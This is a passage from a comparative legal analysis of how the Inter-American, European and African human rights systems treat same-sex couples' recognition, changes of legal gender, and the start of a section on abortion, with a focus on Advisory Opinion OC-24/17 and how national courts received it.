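2. A state that treats people differently on such a ground must pass a strict test. Its aim must be imperative, no less harmful measure may be available, and the benefits must clearly outweigh the harm.
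3. The Convention protects families without prescribing one model. Two people of the same sex who share a lasting bond and support each other are a family.
4. These families must therefore have the same rights as families formed by different-sex couples, including but not limited to property rights.
5. The words "men and women" in Article 17(2) expressly protect one form of marriage. They do not exclude others.
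6. No acceptable aim makes it necessary to exclude same-sex couples from marriage. Procreation cannot be the reason, since many married couples cannot or do not want to have children. Religious convictions deserve respect but cannot determine what the Convention means.
7. A separate institution with the same effects and a different name would also fail the test, because the only purpose of the different name would be to mark these couples out.

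The Inter-American Court holds that states must open their existing institutions, including marriage, to same-sex couples. It departs most clearly from the European Court in reasoning that even a partnership with every legal benefit of marriage would be insufficient, because the separate label carries a stigma.

All seven judges agreed that the Convention protects same-sex couples as families and that states must recognise the rights arising from their relationships. The vote on marriage was six to one, with Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi dissenting. He thought that civil unions or similar arrangements could secure the property rights Costa Rica had asked about. He read Article 17(2) as covering only marriage between a man and a woman, but thought states could still allow same-sex marriage under their own laws.

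The majority recognised that some countries would face slow and politically difficult reforms. It urged them to pursue the changes in good faith but set no deadline. In the meantime, they must give same-sex couples all the rights that come with marriage. A state may therefore offer a civil union with equal rights only as a temporary measure. Vio Grossi found it contradictory to require access to marriage while allowing a transition without it. The two are consistent if the transition concerns only how quickly a state complies, although without a deadline a government could delay for a long time.

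### Do the words "men and women" exclude same-sex couples?

The majority's reading is grammatically possible, because a clause that gives men and women a right to marry does not specify whom they may marry. But Vio Grossi pointed out that almost every other article of the American Convention gives its rights to "everyone", and that marriage meant a union between a man and a woman when states signed the treaty in 1969. The European Court had used the same two arguments in *Schalk and Kopf*.

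Vio Grossi has the better case on original meaning. The majority relied on the principle that human rights treaties are living instruments, and on the idea that states using general terms in a lasting treaty expect the meaning of those terms to develop. It did not claim that the drafters had same-sex couples in mind. Its reasoning works well for "family", which the Convention leaves undefined, but less well for "men and women".

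The conclusion can be defended without that reading, though. Even if Article 17(2) guarantees marriage only to different-sex couples, a state that has created civil marriage still has to comply with Article 24, which requires equal protection in all its laws. Vio Grossi answered that a specific rule on marriage overrides a general rule on equality, and the European Court reasons in much the same way about Articles 12 and 14.

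The difference in wording matters here. Article 17(2) itself makes national conditions for marriage subject to the principle of non-discrimination, so it is harder to treat as an exception to that principle. Vio Grossi read the proviso as barring conditions based on grounds such as race in marriages between a man and a woman. That reading assumes that being of different sexes is part of the definition of marriage, when the dispute is over whether it is instead a condition imposed by national law. The American Convention does not settle that dispute, but its wording gives the Inter-American Court a better argument than the European Court would have had.

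### Does lack of consensus matter?

The Inter-American Court refused to let disagreement among states prolong discrimination, which is convincing once it is clear that the right exists. But Vio Grossi took the disagreement as evidence that states had never agreed to a duty to allow same-sex marriage. He counted only six of the Convention's 23 parties, and eight of the 34 OAS members, with laws on same-sex marriage. Under general treaty law, the parties' later practice can help show what a treaty means. The majority's reasoning does not fully answer him, because it assumes that excluding same-sex couples is discrimination.

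Its better reply is that states agreed to a general ban on discrimination. Applying that ban to a group the drafters overlooked does not require new consent. Whether the ban extends to marriage depends on the equality argument, and the number of states that allow same-sex marriage cannot settle that either way.

Eight states out of 34 would have been far too few to create a duty under the European approach. Schalk and Kopf would probably have won the right to marry in 2010 if their case had been decided under the Inter-American approach. In *Fedotova*, the European Court cited OC-24/17 as evidence of an international trend towards recognising same-sex couples, but did not adopt its conclusion on marriage.

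### Africa: no known ruling on partnerships

As of December 2026, neither the African Court nor the African Commission is known to have decided whether a state must recognise same-sex partnerships. William Courson brought a complaint to the Commission in the 1990s about Zimbabwe's criminal laws on homosexuality, but withdrew it before the Commission could decide. A later dispute over a lesbian organisation's observer status did not concern the recognition of couples.

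A couple could not simply repeat the arguments that succeeded elsewhere, because the African Charter has neither an express right to private life nor a right to marry. They would probably begin with Article 2, which forbids discrimination in Charter rights and ends its list of grounds with an open reference to status. In a 2006 case about political violence in Zimbabwe, the Commission included sexual orientation when it described whom the principle of non-discrimination protects. The decision did not depend on that remark, but the remark suggests that the list can include sexual orientation.

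A same-sex couple claiming discrimination under Article 2 of the African Charter must also rely on another Charter right. They could cite Article 18, which requires the state to protect the family but does not define it, or Article 3, which guarantees equal protection of the law. Even if the claim succeeded, it might secure some form of recognition but not marriage.

A government would also rely on Article 18, whose second paragraph describes the family as the "custodian of morals and traditional values recognized by the community". Many governments would argue that their communities recognise only families founded on a man and a woman. The Maputo Protocol also refers to women and men as equal partners in marriage. No text is decisive for either side, and the couple could answer that Article 18 describes the role of families without limiting who may form one, and that the Protocol's purpose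 is to protect wives from inequality.

Resolution 275, which the African Commission adopted in 2014, helps the couple only a little. It condemns abuses such as murder, rape, arbitrary arrest and blackmail against people because of their real or supposed sexual orientation or gender identity. It urges states to pass and enforce laws against such violence, investigate attacks, prosecute those responsible and protect people who defend the victims' rights. Its preamble recalls the Charter's ban on discrimination in Article 2, which supports applying that ban to gay and lesbian people. But the resolution is not binding and does not expressly call on states to repeal laws against homosexual acts. It also does not mention marriage or partnership, so a government could follow it fully without recognising same-sex couples.

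## Changing legal gender

Almost every state registers a newborn as male or female, and the entry appears on passports, identity cards and other documents. A transgender person, whose gender differs from the sex registered at birth, may have to explain the mismatch whenever someone checks those documents. The European and Inter-American Courts both hold that a state must let such a person change the entry, but they disagree about the conditions a state may set. Neither has held that a state must offer an entry other than male or female.

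### The procedure in OC-24/17

In its request for the advisory opinion that dealt with marriage, Costa Rica first asked whether it had to let people change their name to match their gender identity, and whether it could make them go to court to do so. Under its civil code, a judge had to publish the application for a name change in the official gazette, allow 15 days for objections, hear the public prosecutor and obtain the applicant's police record.

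The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the right covers the photograph and the recorded sex as well as the name, and that states must provide a procedure for changing them. It set these conditions:

1. The applicant's own sense of their gender decides what the record should say. The state must update its other records itself, so that the applicant does not have to apply to one office after another.
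2. The applicant's free and informed consent is enough. The state may not ask for medical or psychological certificates, a police record or proof that the applicant is unmarried.
3. The state may not require surgery, sterilisation or hormone treatment.
4. The procedure is confidential, and the new documents must not show that anything has changed. Competent authorities may still consult the old entry where national law allows it.
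5. The procedure must be quick and, as far as possible, free. Cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex registered at birth, pay nothing to have their gender recognised.

States may have either a court or an administrative office handle requests, though the judges thought an administrative office or a notary better suited. Whoever handles the request may refuse it only if the applicant's consent was not free and informed. Costa Rica's civil code was therefore acceptable only if the authorities reinterpreted it to provide a simple administrative procedure.

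Children have the same right, subject to safeguards based on their best interests, their growing maturity and their right to be heard. The Court set no minimum age. It cited Argentina's law as an example of good practice. Under that law, a child applies through legal representatives with the help of a children's lawyer. If the representatives refuse, a judge decides.

### The reasoning from autonomy and identity

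The American Convention does not mention gender identity, so the Court derived the right from several articles. It reads the right to liberty in Article 7 broadly, as a right to organise one's life according to one's own convictions, and the right to privacy in Article 11 as covering how people see themselves and present themselves to others. Together these protect a person's identity, which includes gender. Articles 3 and 18 protect legal personality and the right to a name, and the state gives effect to both through its registers. If a register does not match someone's identity, the state fails to recognise part of who they are.

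The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' ban on medical certificates follows from its view that gender is a matter of self-definition, which leaves a doctor with nothing to verify. The court also thought that asking for a certificate treats being transgender as an illness.

The most contestable step is the Court's view that recorded sex depends on how the person concerned understands it and is not an objective fact. Many governments would reject that view, but the duty to allow a change does not depend on it. A government could regard sex as biological and still accept that an identity card should describe people as they live, because people whose cards do not can lose jobs and face violence. The Court's view matters more for the ban on certificates, since a government that does not share it has more reason to want an outside check.

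Governments also argue that easy changes would make public records unreliable. The Court answered that a change leaves earlier debts, contracts and family obligations intact, and that the state can keep its own records consistent. This answer deals well with fraud, but less completely with laws that treat men and women differently, such as those on pension ages or military service.

### A binding order against Honduras

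Vicky Hernández was a transgender woman, sex worker and activist in San Pedro Sula. On the night of 28 June 2009, during a coup, Honduras was under a curfew that left only soldiers and police on the streets. According to her friends, a police patrol tried to arrest the group she was with, and they scattered. She was dead by the next day, and investigators recorded her as a man, classed the killing as a possible crime of passion and did not consider whether she was killed because of her gender identity.

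In *Vicky Hernández v. Honduras* (2021), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for Hernández's death and for violating her right to gender identity. It gave the state two years to adopt a gender recognition procedure that met the conditions in the Court's advisory opinion OC-24/17. The order made those conditions, which had until then been advisory, binding on Honduras alone.

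Honduras objected that nobody had shown that its registry ever refused Hernández a change. The Court replied that the lack of any procedure for such changes had contributed to the failures in the investigation. That link is rather weak, since prejudiced investigators might have ignored a correct identity card too. The order is easier to defend as a measure to prevent similar violations. But because no registry had turned Hernández away, the Court did not have to decide whether a registry may refuse people who don't meet a particular condition, such as having a diagnosis, and a government elsewhere could still argue that it may.

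Honduras had not carried out the order by December 2024, according to Agencia Presentes' *Honduras 2024* (2024). In October 2025 the Court ruled against Honduras again, in the case of Leonela Zelaya, a transgender woman who died in 2004. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Leonela Zelaya y otra vs. Honduras* (2026) states that police unlawfully detained her three times in the year she died and that the authorities disregarded her gender identity when they investigated her death.

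### What European states may still require

The European Court established the duty to recognise a change of gender in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), a case brought by a transgender woman who had had surgery. European states had no common approach to the legal problems involved, but the Court gave more weight to a continuing international trend towards recognition.

*Goodwin* left open what a state could require of people who had not had surgery. In *A.P., Garçon and Nicot v. France* (2017), the Court held that a state may not make recognition depend on sterilisation, or on treatment very likely to cause it, because such a rule makes people give up their physical integrity to have their private life respected. But the Court allowed France to require a psychiatric diagnosis and a medical examination. The World Health Organization then still classed "transsexualism" as a mental disorder,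 and very few European states granted recognition without a diagnosis.

A case from last year shows how much the Court's position has changed since. T.H., a Czech citizen registered as male, identifies as neither a man nor a woman and had asked since 2012 for a neutral entry or, failing that, a female one. Czech personal numbers reveal a person's sex, because women have 50 added to their month of birth. The authorities refused to change the number without surgery that would have made T.H. infertile. In 2021 the Czech Constitutional Court fell one vote short of striking down the rules. It annulled the surgery requirement in another case in 2024, with effect from 30 June 2025.

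In *Case of T.H. v. the Czech Republic* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8, which the government did not dispute. The judgment is ambiguous about whether states may require a diagnosis. The judges repeated that this requirement had struck a fair balance in 2017, but they pointed out that the World Health Organization no longer treats being transgender as a mental disorder, which weakens the earlier reasoning. They also accepted that states may use strict procedures to check why someone wants a change, and welcomed the Czech Constitutional Court's 2024 ruling, which had suggested opinions from several independent sexologists as a milder alternative to surgery. No later Strasbourg ruling is known to forbid a diagnosis requirement.

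European states set very different requirements for changing legal gender. In March 2024 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights counted eleven member states that accepted the applicant's own declaration and at least eleven that still required sterilisation or other invasive treatment. If more states adopt self-declaration, the European Court could eventually cite a consensus against requiring a diagnosis.

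A state may also take an existing marriage into account. In *Hämäläinen v. Finland* (2014), a transgender woman wanted to stay married to her wife. Finland did not then allow same-sex marriage and would recognise her gender only if the couple divorced or turned their marriage into a registered partnership. The European Court found no violation, because the partnership offered almost the same legal protection. OC-24/17 rules out this condition. It also requires states to open marriage to same-sex couples, which removes the reason for the condition.

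### A marker other than male or female

In *Y v. France* (2023), a person born with physical characteristics that do not fit typical definitions of male or female asked to have "male" on their birth certificate replaced with "neutral" or "intersex". The European Court found no violation because European states had not agreed on the issue and a third category would have affected many French laws based on two sexes.

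T.H.'s case might have reopened the question, but the judges treated it as a request to change from male to female. Verfassungsblog's *A Door Opened, But Not Fully* (2025) criticises the judges for treating a non-binary person's claim as a binary one. They had some basis for this, because T.H. had told the Czech courts that the request was for a female entry, since Czech law offered no third option, and did not challenge the lack of one in Strasbourg. The judgment therefore neither requires a third marker nor rules one out.

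The Inter-American position is also unsettled. OC-24/17 holds that people with "diverse gender identities must be recognized as such", but it does not expressly require a third marker. A non-binary applicant could fairly argue that a choice between male and female does not provide that recognition. A government could answer that the procedure was designed for changing an entry and does not oblige states to create new categories.

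### One applicant in both systems

Suppose a bus driver registered as male has lived as a woman for years. She has had no surgery, takes no hormones and has no diagnosis. She asks the civil registry to change her name and recorded sex.

In a country in the Americas that follows Advisory Opinion OC-24/17, a trans woman applies to change her legal gender by signing a declaration. The official checks that she understands the request and is making it freely, then issues new documents. Her existing debts and her duties to her children stay the same. If the registry refuses because she has no medical certificate, it breaches the American Convention as the Inter-American Court interprets it, but she may have to spend years in national courts and before the Inter-American Commission to prove it.

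In Europe the result depends on where she lives. About eleven states would accept her declaration. In others the registry could send her to a psychiatrist, and if she refused and complained to the European Court, she would probably lose under the 2017 ruling. With a diagnosis, her position would be much stronger, because the registry could not then require sterilising surgery. Whether it could require hormone treatment is harder to predict, since the Court's ban covers treatment that is very likely to cause sterility and may not cover every hormone therapy.

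The European and Inter-American courts disagree about whether a state may require a psychiatric diagnosis before it changes someone's legal gender, even though both treaties protect the relevant right, private life, in similar words. The American Convention also has separate rights to a name and to legal personality, which the European Convention lacks, but those rights mainly support the duty to recognise a change, which the European Court accepts anyway.

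### Africa

Neither the African Court nor the African Commission is known to have ruled on changing a person's recorded sex. The Commission's Resolution 275, on violence, sets no rules for identity documents. An applicant could rely on Article 5 of the African Charter, which protects human dignity and the recognition of a person's legal status. The protection of legal status resembles the right to legal personality that the Inter-American Court relied on.

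### How EU law reopened recognition in Bulgaria

In 2020 the European Court held in *Y.T. v. Bulgaria* that Bulgaria had violated Article 8 by refusing legal recognition to a transgender man. In February 2023 the civil judges of the Supreme Court of Cassation, Bulgaria's highest civil court, nevertheless ruled that national law did not let courts change a transgender person's recorded sex. The broadcaster BNT reported a vote of 28 to 21. Verfassungsblog's *Barring Legal Gender Reassignment in Bulgaria* (2023) explains that the decision bound the lower courts in pending and future cases.

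In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-43/24* (2026), known as *Shipova*, that a member state breaches EU law if it does not let a national who has used the right to free movement change their recorded gender. The case concerned a Bulgarian transgender woman living in Italy whose documents still described her as male. EU citizens have the right to live in other member states, and their own state must issue them identity documents for that purpose. A document that conflicts with how its holder looks and lives makes that right harder to use. The European Association of Private International Law's *CJEU* (2026) reports that the judges read the free movement rules in the light of the right to private life in the EU Charter.

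On 22 July Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation ruled in favour of four applicants, including the woman in Italy. According to the *Joint statement* by TGEU (a European transgender rights network) and three other campaign groups, the judges found that nothing in the constitution prohibits recognition and that courts may not demand surgery. But they still required a mental health diagnosis and hormone treatment. Both requirements would fail the test in OC-24/17. The European Court would probably accept the diagnosis requirement, but TGEU doubts that the hormone requirement is compatible with the Court's case law.

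EU law achieved more here mainly because a Bulgarian judge must set aside national law that conflicts with it. *Shipova* held that contrary rulings from higher national courts do not bind that judge. A Strasbourg judgment obliges the state to comply but largely leaves the state's own institutions to decide how, and Bulgaria's had failed to act. Unlike the Strasbourg court, the Luxembourg court starts by asking whether a national rule obstructs movement between member states and whether the state can justify it, so disagreement among European countries matters less. The Charter also allows EU law to protect a right more fully than the Convention does.

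*Shipova* draws much of its substance from the European Court of Human Rights. *Building on Strasbourg* (Ertuna Lagrand, 2026) traces the judgment's use of that court's gender identity cases and credits it with an original contribution on EU citizenship. *Shipova* does not require self-declaration or a third gender marker.

It also protects fewer people than the Convention, which covers everyone in Bulgaria. After the March ruling, campaigners quoted in Irish Legal News' *Bulgarian trans woman wins in landmark proceedings before EU court* warned that Bulgarians who had never used their free movement rights still had no effective way to change their records. The July decision may help them, because the Bulgarian judges also relied on the equal dignity of all people, wherever they have lived. But until parliament creates a procedure, they will depend on lower courts to apply that reasoning.

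## How courts and legislatures in the Americas received Advisory Opinion OC-24/17

Costa Rica requested OC-24/17, but the Inter-American Court addressed its conclusions on marriage and legal gender to the whole region. Since the Court published the opinion in January 2018, national courts have had to decide how much weight to give it. Judges in Costa Rica and Ecuador relied on it to open marriage to same-sex couples, while judges in Peru and Panama refused to recognise same-sex marriages celebrated abroad.

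### Does an advisory opinion bind a state that did not ask for it?

The American Convention makes only the Inter-American Court's judgments binding, but in OC-24/17 the Court reasoned that national authorities must base conventionality control on its advisory opinions as well. It then described advisory opinions more modestly, as guidance that helps states avoid violations. It also said the opinion had "legal relevance" for every OAS member state, including those that never ratified the Convention.

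These passages leave room for three answers:

1. The opinion binds every party to the Convention through conventionality control. This assumes that the Convention means what the Court takes it to mean, whether the Court is deciding a dispute or giving advice.
2. The opinion carries authority that a national court must weigh but may reject for good reasons. This assumes that states chose the Court to interpret the treaty without promising to adopt every interpretation.
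3. The opinion binds no one, and a national court may disregard it. This assumes that only consent can bind a state, and that states consented only to judgments in their own cases.

Arévalo Ramírez and Rousset Siri (2023), in *Compliance with Advisory Opinions in the Inter-American Human Rights System*, argue that advisory opinions are binding. They accept that no treaty provision makes them so, and rely instead on the Court's role as final interpreter of the Convention. IGSD also counts advisory opinions among the interpretations that national authorities must follow. If Peru can learn what the Convention requires from a judgment against Chile, it is hard to see why it could not learn this from an opinion requested by Costa Rica. But this argument is no stronger than the doctrine it depends on, conventionality control, which requires national authorities to follow the Court's interpretations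 of the Convention.

An advisory opinion also lacks some of the safeguards of a trial, because no government has to defend its law against a particular complaint and no victim has to prove harm. The Court partly made up for this by inviting wide participation. It considered 91 written submissions and heard 40 participants speak at the hearing. Nine states besides Costa Rica sent observations, including Panama, Guatemala and Bolivia but not Peru or Ecuador.

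Judge Vio Grossi argued in his dissent that the Court could not use an advisory opinion to amend the Convention or to order states to do anything. The legal scholar Bailliet likewise notes that such opinions are thought to encourage compliance rather than compel it. Vio Grossi accepted, however, that a state may choose to treat advisory opinions as binding under its own law, and gave Costa Rica as an example.

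The second answer fits the Convention best. In 1997 the Court held that an advisory opinion is not binding in the way a judgment is, but has "undeniable legal effect". Contesse (2021) points out in *The Rule of Advice in International Human Rights Law* that the Court did not explain what that effect was. At the least, an opinion shows how the Court would probably decide a later dispute, so a state that ignores it should expect to lose such a case.

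Contesse also argues that the Court misused its advisory power on marriage and put the regional system at risk. He is not hostile to the cause, having represented the mother in the *Atala Riffo* custody case. Petitions about same-sex couples were already pending before the Inter-American Commission against Costa Rica, Chile and Mexico. One participant asked the Court to reject Costa Rica's request because an answer would covertly settle those cases. The Court had rejected a Costa Rican request in 1991 for much the same reason, but this time it held that pending petitions did not by themselves prevent it from answering. Waiting for one of those cases would have taken longer but could have produced a judgment that at least one state was plainly bound to obey.

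### Costa Rica: an election and a deadline

The opinion came out less than four weeks before the first round of Costa Rica's presidential election. Fabricio Alvarado, an evangelical legislator, campaigned against it. Contesse's *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity in Inter-American Human Rights Law* (2019) credits the opinion with turning him from a candidate with little support into the front-runner. QCostarica's *Constitutional Court orders Congress to legislate same-sex marriage in Costa Rica* mentions only a possible effect. The timing makes Contesse's explanation plausible. Fabricio Alvarado won the first round in February but lost the April run-off to Carlos Alvarado, who supported same-sex marriage.

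Costa Rican officials began to apply the opinion before the courts had ruled. The attorney general's office concluded that the opinion bound the country's judges. The electoral tribunal, which runs the civil registry, let people change their names to match their gender identity. It also accepted applications to register same-sex marriages, but would not complete the registrations while the Family Code prohibited such marriages.

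In November 2015, before the opinion was issued, a claimant named Castrillo Fernández asked for that prohibition to be annulled, according to the judgment of Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber (2018). On 8 August 2018 a majority of the Chamber, which is part of the Supreme Court, struck down Article 14(6) of the Family Code. It gave the legislature 18 months from the judgment's publication in November to change the law, citing courts in Austria, South Africa, Taiwan and elsewhere that had also delayed the effect of their rulings. The legislature passed no marriage law, so the ban lapsed on 26 May 2020 and same-sex couples could marry.

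The Chamber set out to implement OC-24/17, as it had an earlier advisory opinion. Costa Rica had also requested that opinion, which addressed whether journalists could be made to join a professional association. In its 1995 ruling on the value of the Inter-American Court's interpretations, the Chamber used the opinion to strike down the membership rule.

Judge Nancy Hernández López, who agreed with the result in 2018, considered it beyond dispute that advisory opinions bind Costa Rica, especially those it has requested. She relied on a 1983 agreement in which Costa Rica, as host of the Inter-American Court, promised to give effect to the Court's resolutions. Her argument applies only to Costa Rica, because no other country hosts the Court. Judge Hernández Gutiérrez dissented, partly because a petition against Costa Rica was already before the Commission.

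The opinion still affects Costa Rican cases. Laura Flórez-Estrada and Jazmín Elizondo were able to marry in 2015, when same-sex marriage was still banned, because a registry error listed Elizondo as male. The state sued in 2016 to annul the marriage. In June, The Tico Times' *Costa Rica's Landmark Same-Sex Marriage Stands as Court Tosses Annulment Case* (2026) reported that a family court had rejected the claim. The judge cited OC-24/17 and, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *Juzgado de Familia rechaza demanda de nulidad contra el primer matrimonio igualitario* (2026), noted that the Constitutional Chamber had treated the ban as void from the day it was enacted. The couple could have married again after 2020, but they wanted their original marriage date restored.

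### Ecuador: an opinion against the words of the constitution

In Ecuador, striking down an ordinary statute would not have been enough to allow same-sex marriage, because Article 67 of the constitution describes marriage as a union between a man and a woman. Lower courts hearing claims by same-sex couples referred the question to the Constitutional Court, which ruled for the couples by five votes to four on 12 June 2019.

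The majority relied on Article 424 of the constitution, under which human rights treaties prevail when they recognise more favourable rights. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The American Convention is such a treaty, and OC-24/17 is an authoritative interpretation of it that Ecuador must follow.
2. On that interpretation, the Convention gives same-sex couples a right to marry.
3. Article 67 protects marriage between a man and a woman without forbidding other marriages. The Convention therefore adds to the constitution and does not contradict it.
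4. Excluding same-sex couples serves no valid purpose, so the registry must let them marry.

The majority also thought that advisory opinions had considerable democratic legitimacy, because the Inter-American Court lets anyone interested submit arguments. The dissenting judges gave the opinion much less weight. They cited the Court's 1997 statement that its advisory opinions lack the binding force of its judgments, and noted that legal scholars generally attribute the opinions' effect to moral authority. In their view, Article 67 reserved marriage for a man and a woman, and only a constitutional amendment could change that.

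The third step is the easiest to challenge. It takes the Inter-American Court's argument about the words "men and women" in the Convention and applies it to Ecuador's constitution, whose wording is more restrictive. But if Article 424 gives priority to a more favourable treaty right, the couples could win even if the dissenters read Article 67 correctly. The outcome would then depend on whether an advisory opinion can establish what the treaty right is.

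Costa Rica and Ecuador therefore both had grounds in their own law for following OC-24/17. Such grounds do not guarantee acceptance, since Guatemala's constitution also gives human rights treaties precedence over national law, but its judges have not ordered the registry to marry same-sex couples.

### Refusals in Peru, Panama and Guatemala

Óscar Ugarteche, a Peruvian economist, married his Mexican partner in Mexico City in 2010, and Peru's registry refused to record the marriage. In November 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal rejected his claim by four votes to three. The majority relied on Peruvian law, which defines marriage as a union between a man and a woman. The decision conflicts with the view that OC-24/17 bound Peruvian judges. The same tribunal had earlier treated the reasoning in the Inter-American Court's judgments as binding on national authorities. The two positions are consistent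 only if advisory opinions, unlike judgments, do not bind those authorities.

Panama's executive and Supreme Court responded differently. In January 2018 the vice-president announced that the country would comply with OC-24/17. Since 2016 the Supreme Court had been considering cases brought by couples who had married abroad and wanted Panama to recognise their marriages. In a ruling dated 16 February 2023, it upheld the family code's restriction of marriage to a man and a woman. According to The Tico Times' *Panama's Supreme Court Rules Against Same-Sex Marriage* (2023), the judges called same-sex marriage a legitimate "aspiration" but not a human right, and held that it "lacks conventional and constitutional recognition".

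"Conventional" here refers to treaties such as the American Convention. Panama's judges therefore rejected the Inter-American Court's conclusion that the Convention protects same-sex marriage, in addition to denying that an advisory opinion could bind them.

Guatemala's position is not fully settled. In July, the gay rights organisation Lambda asked the Constitutional Court to strike down part of Article 78 of the Civil Code, which defines marriage as between a man and a woman. KET Brussels' *Guatemala's marriage equality case could redraw the country's queer future* (2026) reports that the activists relied on the constitution's guarantee of equality and said they were not seeking new rights. The court could therefore reject their arguments without deciding whether OC-24/17 was binding.

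The judges unanimously ruled against Lambda within weeks, but Crossmap News' *Guatemala's top court unanimously rejects same-sex marriage challenge* (2026) calls the challenge they rejected "provisional". Guatemalan law lets the court suspend a provision while it considers whether the provision is constitutional. The judges may have refused only that suspension, and if so, they have not yet decided whether the definition of marriage is constitutional.

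### Bolivia: a marriage for one couple

On 7 August 2026, after almost four years of trying, two women married in Santa Cruz de la Sierra and became the first same-sex couple to marry in Bolivia. According to PILA's *Same-sex couple marry in Bolivia following four years of litigation* (2026), they went through a long administrative procedure and then brought two constitutional actions. In March a constitutional chamber ordered the registry to recognise their union as a civil marriage.

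The order covers only this couple, and Human Rights Watch's *Bolivia's First Same-Sex Marriage Is a Historic Step Forward* (2026) stresses that marriage equality is still not guaranteed nationwide. The Plurinational Constitutional Court must review the order and could use the case to set a precedent. Until it does, the marriage does not show that Bolivia as a whole has accepted OC-24/17.

The reviewing judges will face much the same problem as Ecuador's judges did. Article 63 of Bolivia's constitution still describes marriage as a bond between a woman and a man (MercoPress, 2026), but Article 256 gives preference to human rights treaties that declare more favourable rights. The judges could use Article 256 to adopt the Ecuadorian reasoning, or they could conclude that an advisory opinion is too weak a basis for departing from Article 63.

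In December 2020 David Aruquipa and Guido Montaño registered Bolivia's first same-sex free union, a status similar to marriage, after a La Paz court ruled for them. The Constitutional Court later confirmed that same-sex couples could enter such unions, and the registry opened them nationwide in 2023. OC-24/17 accepts a separate status like this only as a temporary step.

### The opinion's effect on legal gender

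The part of OC-24/17 on legal gender met less resistance in some countries, and its effects are harder to isolate. In May 2018 Chile's Supreme Court held by three votes to two that a transgender person could change their name without surgery or hormone treatment. The judges cited the opinion only in passing. Contesse thinks the Inter-American Court's case law, including OC-24/17, also influenced the gender identity law Chile adopted later that year.

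In 2018, a judge in Ecuador relied partly on OC-24/17 to let a nine-year-old transgender girl change her name. The registry appealed. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Court Affirms Adolescents' Right to Gender Recognition* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court has since ruled, in the case of a 15-year-old, that the registry may not automatically refuse to change the gender marker of anyone under 18. The ruling is consistent with OC-24/17, which sets no minimum age.

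Argentina has let people change their recorded sex by declaration since 2012, five years before OC-24/17. Decree 476/2021 added an "X" option to identity documents, which the opinion does not expressly require. Arévalo Ramírez and Rousset Siri attribute the decree to the opinion, but the opinion gave Argentina support for a policy it had largely developed itself.

The opinion has had little visible effect in Paraguay. Ferreira (2026), in *Del caso “Fidel-Fidela” a hoy*, reports that lawsuits to correct identity documents have made no progress, although the first one dates from 1993.

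### Legislatures, and changes with other causes

Chile's Congress passed a same-sex marriage law in December 2021, four years after the Inter-American Court adopted OC-24/17, but the process began when campaigners petitioned the Inter-American Commission in 2012. In a 2016 settlement, the government promised to work towards a marriage law, and President Michelle Bachelet sent Congress a bill in August 2017, before the Court adopted the opinion. The Inter-American system influenced Chile mainly through that petition and settlement, though OC-24/17 may have given the bill's supporters another argument.

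Mexico's reforms also had earlier causes. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that state bans on same-sex marriage violated the federal constitution, and the remaining states legalized these marriages one by one until 2022.

Some legislatures moved in the opposite direction. Honduras, whose constitution has banned same-sex marriage since 2005, made the ban harder to repeal in 2021. Guatemala's Congress approved a ban in March 2022, in a bill that also increased penalties for abortion. The president threatened a veto, and a week later Congress shelved the bill with 119 votes in favour, according to a post quoted in Washington Blade's *Guatemala lawmakers table same-sex marriage ban bill* (2022).

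Paraguay is debating a more limited measure, a civil contract for same-sex partners. Ramírez (2026), in *Contrato civil entre personas del mismo sexo*, reports that a pastor opposed the bill, arguing that couples could already protect their property through wills and companies. Russia made a similar argument before the European Court of Human Rights and lost. Like Bolivia's free unions, the contract would fall short of what OC-24/17 ultimately requires.

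### How many states now allow same-sex marriage

As of December 2026, eight of the 23 parties to the American Convention (24 if Venezuela is still a party) allow same-sex couples to marry nationwide.

| State | Nationwide since | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2010 | Statute |
| Uruguay | 2013 | Statute |
| Brazil | 2013 | Order of the National Justice Council, after a Supreme Court ruling on unions |
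| Colombia | 2016 | Constitutional Court ruling |
| Ecuador | 2019 | Constitutional Court ruling that applied OC-24/17 |
| Costa Rica | 2020 | Constitutional Chamber ruling that applied OC-24/17 |
| Chile | 2022 | Statute passed in 2021 |
| Mexico | 2022 | State laws and court rulings, after a 2015 Supreme Court decision |

Vio Grossi's figure of six parties in 2017 is not directly comparable. It seems to be based on a looser measure, since only four of these states then allowed same-sex marriage nationwide.

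The number has doubled since the opinion, but that does not show the opinion caused the increase. Only the Ecuadorian and Costa Rican changes rest on it directly. The evidence is strongest for Ecuador, where the majority needed the opinion to overcome a restrictive constitutional text and won by a single vote. It is also fairly strong for Costa Rica, where the Constitutional Chamber had upheld the same ban in 2006. This suggests the opinion changed the result, although the Chamber's membership and public attitudes had changed too.

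The count could also understate the opinion's influence. Arévalo Ramírez and Rousset Siri describe a "silent influence", in which officials adopt a standard from an advisory opinion without naming their source, partly to avoid a dispute over whether the opinion binds them. The count also leaves out changes to legal gender, and it does not show whether the opinion hardened opposition in countries that still refuse to marry same-sex couples.

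A petition before the Inter-American Commission challenges Honduras's constitutional ban on same-sex marriage under the Convention. If the Commission sends the case to the Court and the Court follows OC-24/17, Honduras would have to comply with the judgment and could no longer argue that the Court had only given advice.

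## Abortion and the protection of prenatal life

The Inter-American Court went further than the European Court on marriage and legal gender, but it has been much more cautious about abortion. It has never held that the American Convention gives women a general right to end a pregnancy, and the European Court has expressly declined to find such a right in the European Convention. Only the African system has a treaty that expressly requires states to allow abortion, and it does so only in certain circumstances.

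### What the treaties say

| Treaty | Wording | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| American Convention, Article 4(1) | The law must protect the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception" | 23, or 24 with Venezuela |
| European Convention, Article 2 | The law must protect "everyone's right to life"; no mention of conception or abortion | 46 |
| Maputo Protocol, Article 14(2)(c) | States must authorise "medical abortion" after sexual assault, rape or incest, and where pregnancy endangers the woman's mental and physical health, her life or the life of the foetus | At least 44 of the African Union's 55 members |

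The American Convention's wording seems the least favourable to abortion, but its drafters included the words "in general" in Article 4(1) partly because some states already allowed abortion in certain circumstances. The Inter-American Commission noted this in 1981 when it rejected a complaint about abortion in the United States. Mexico ratified the Convention with a declaration that Article 4(1) does not oblige it to protect life from conception.

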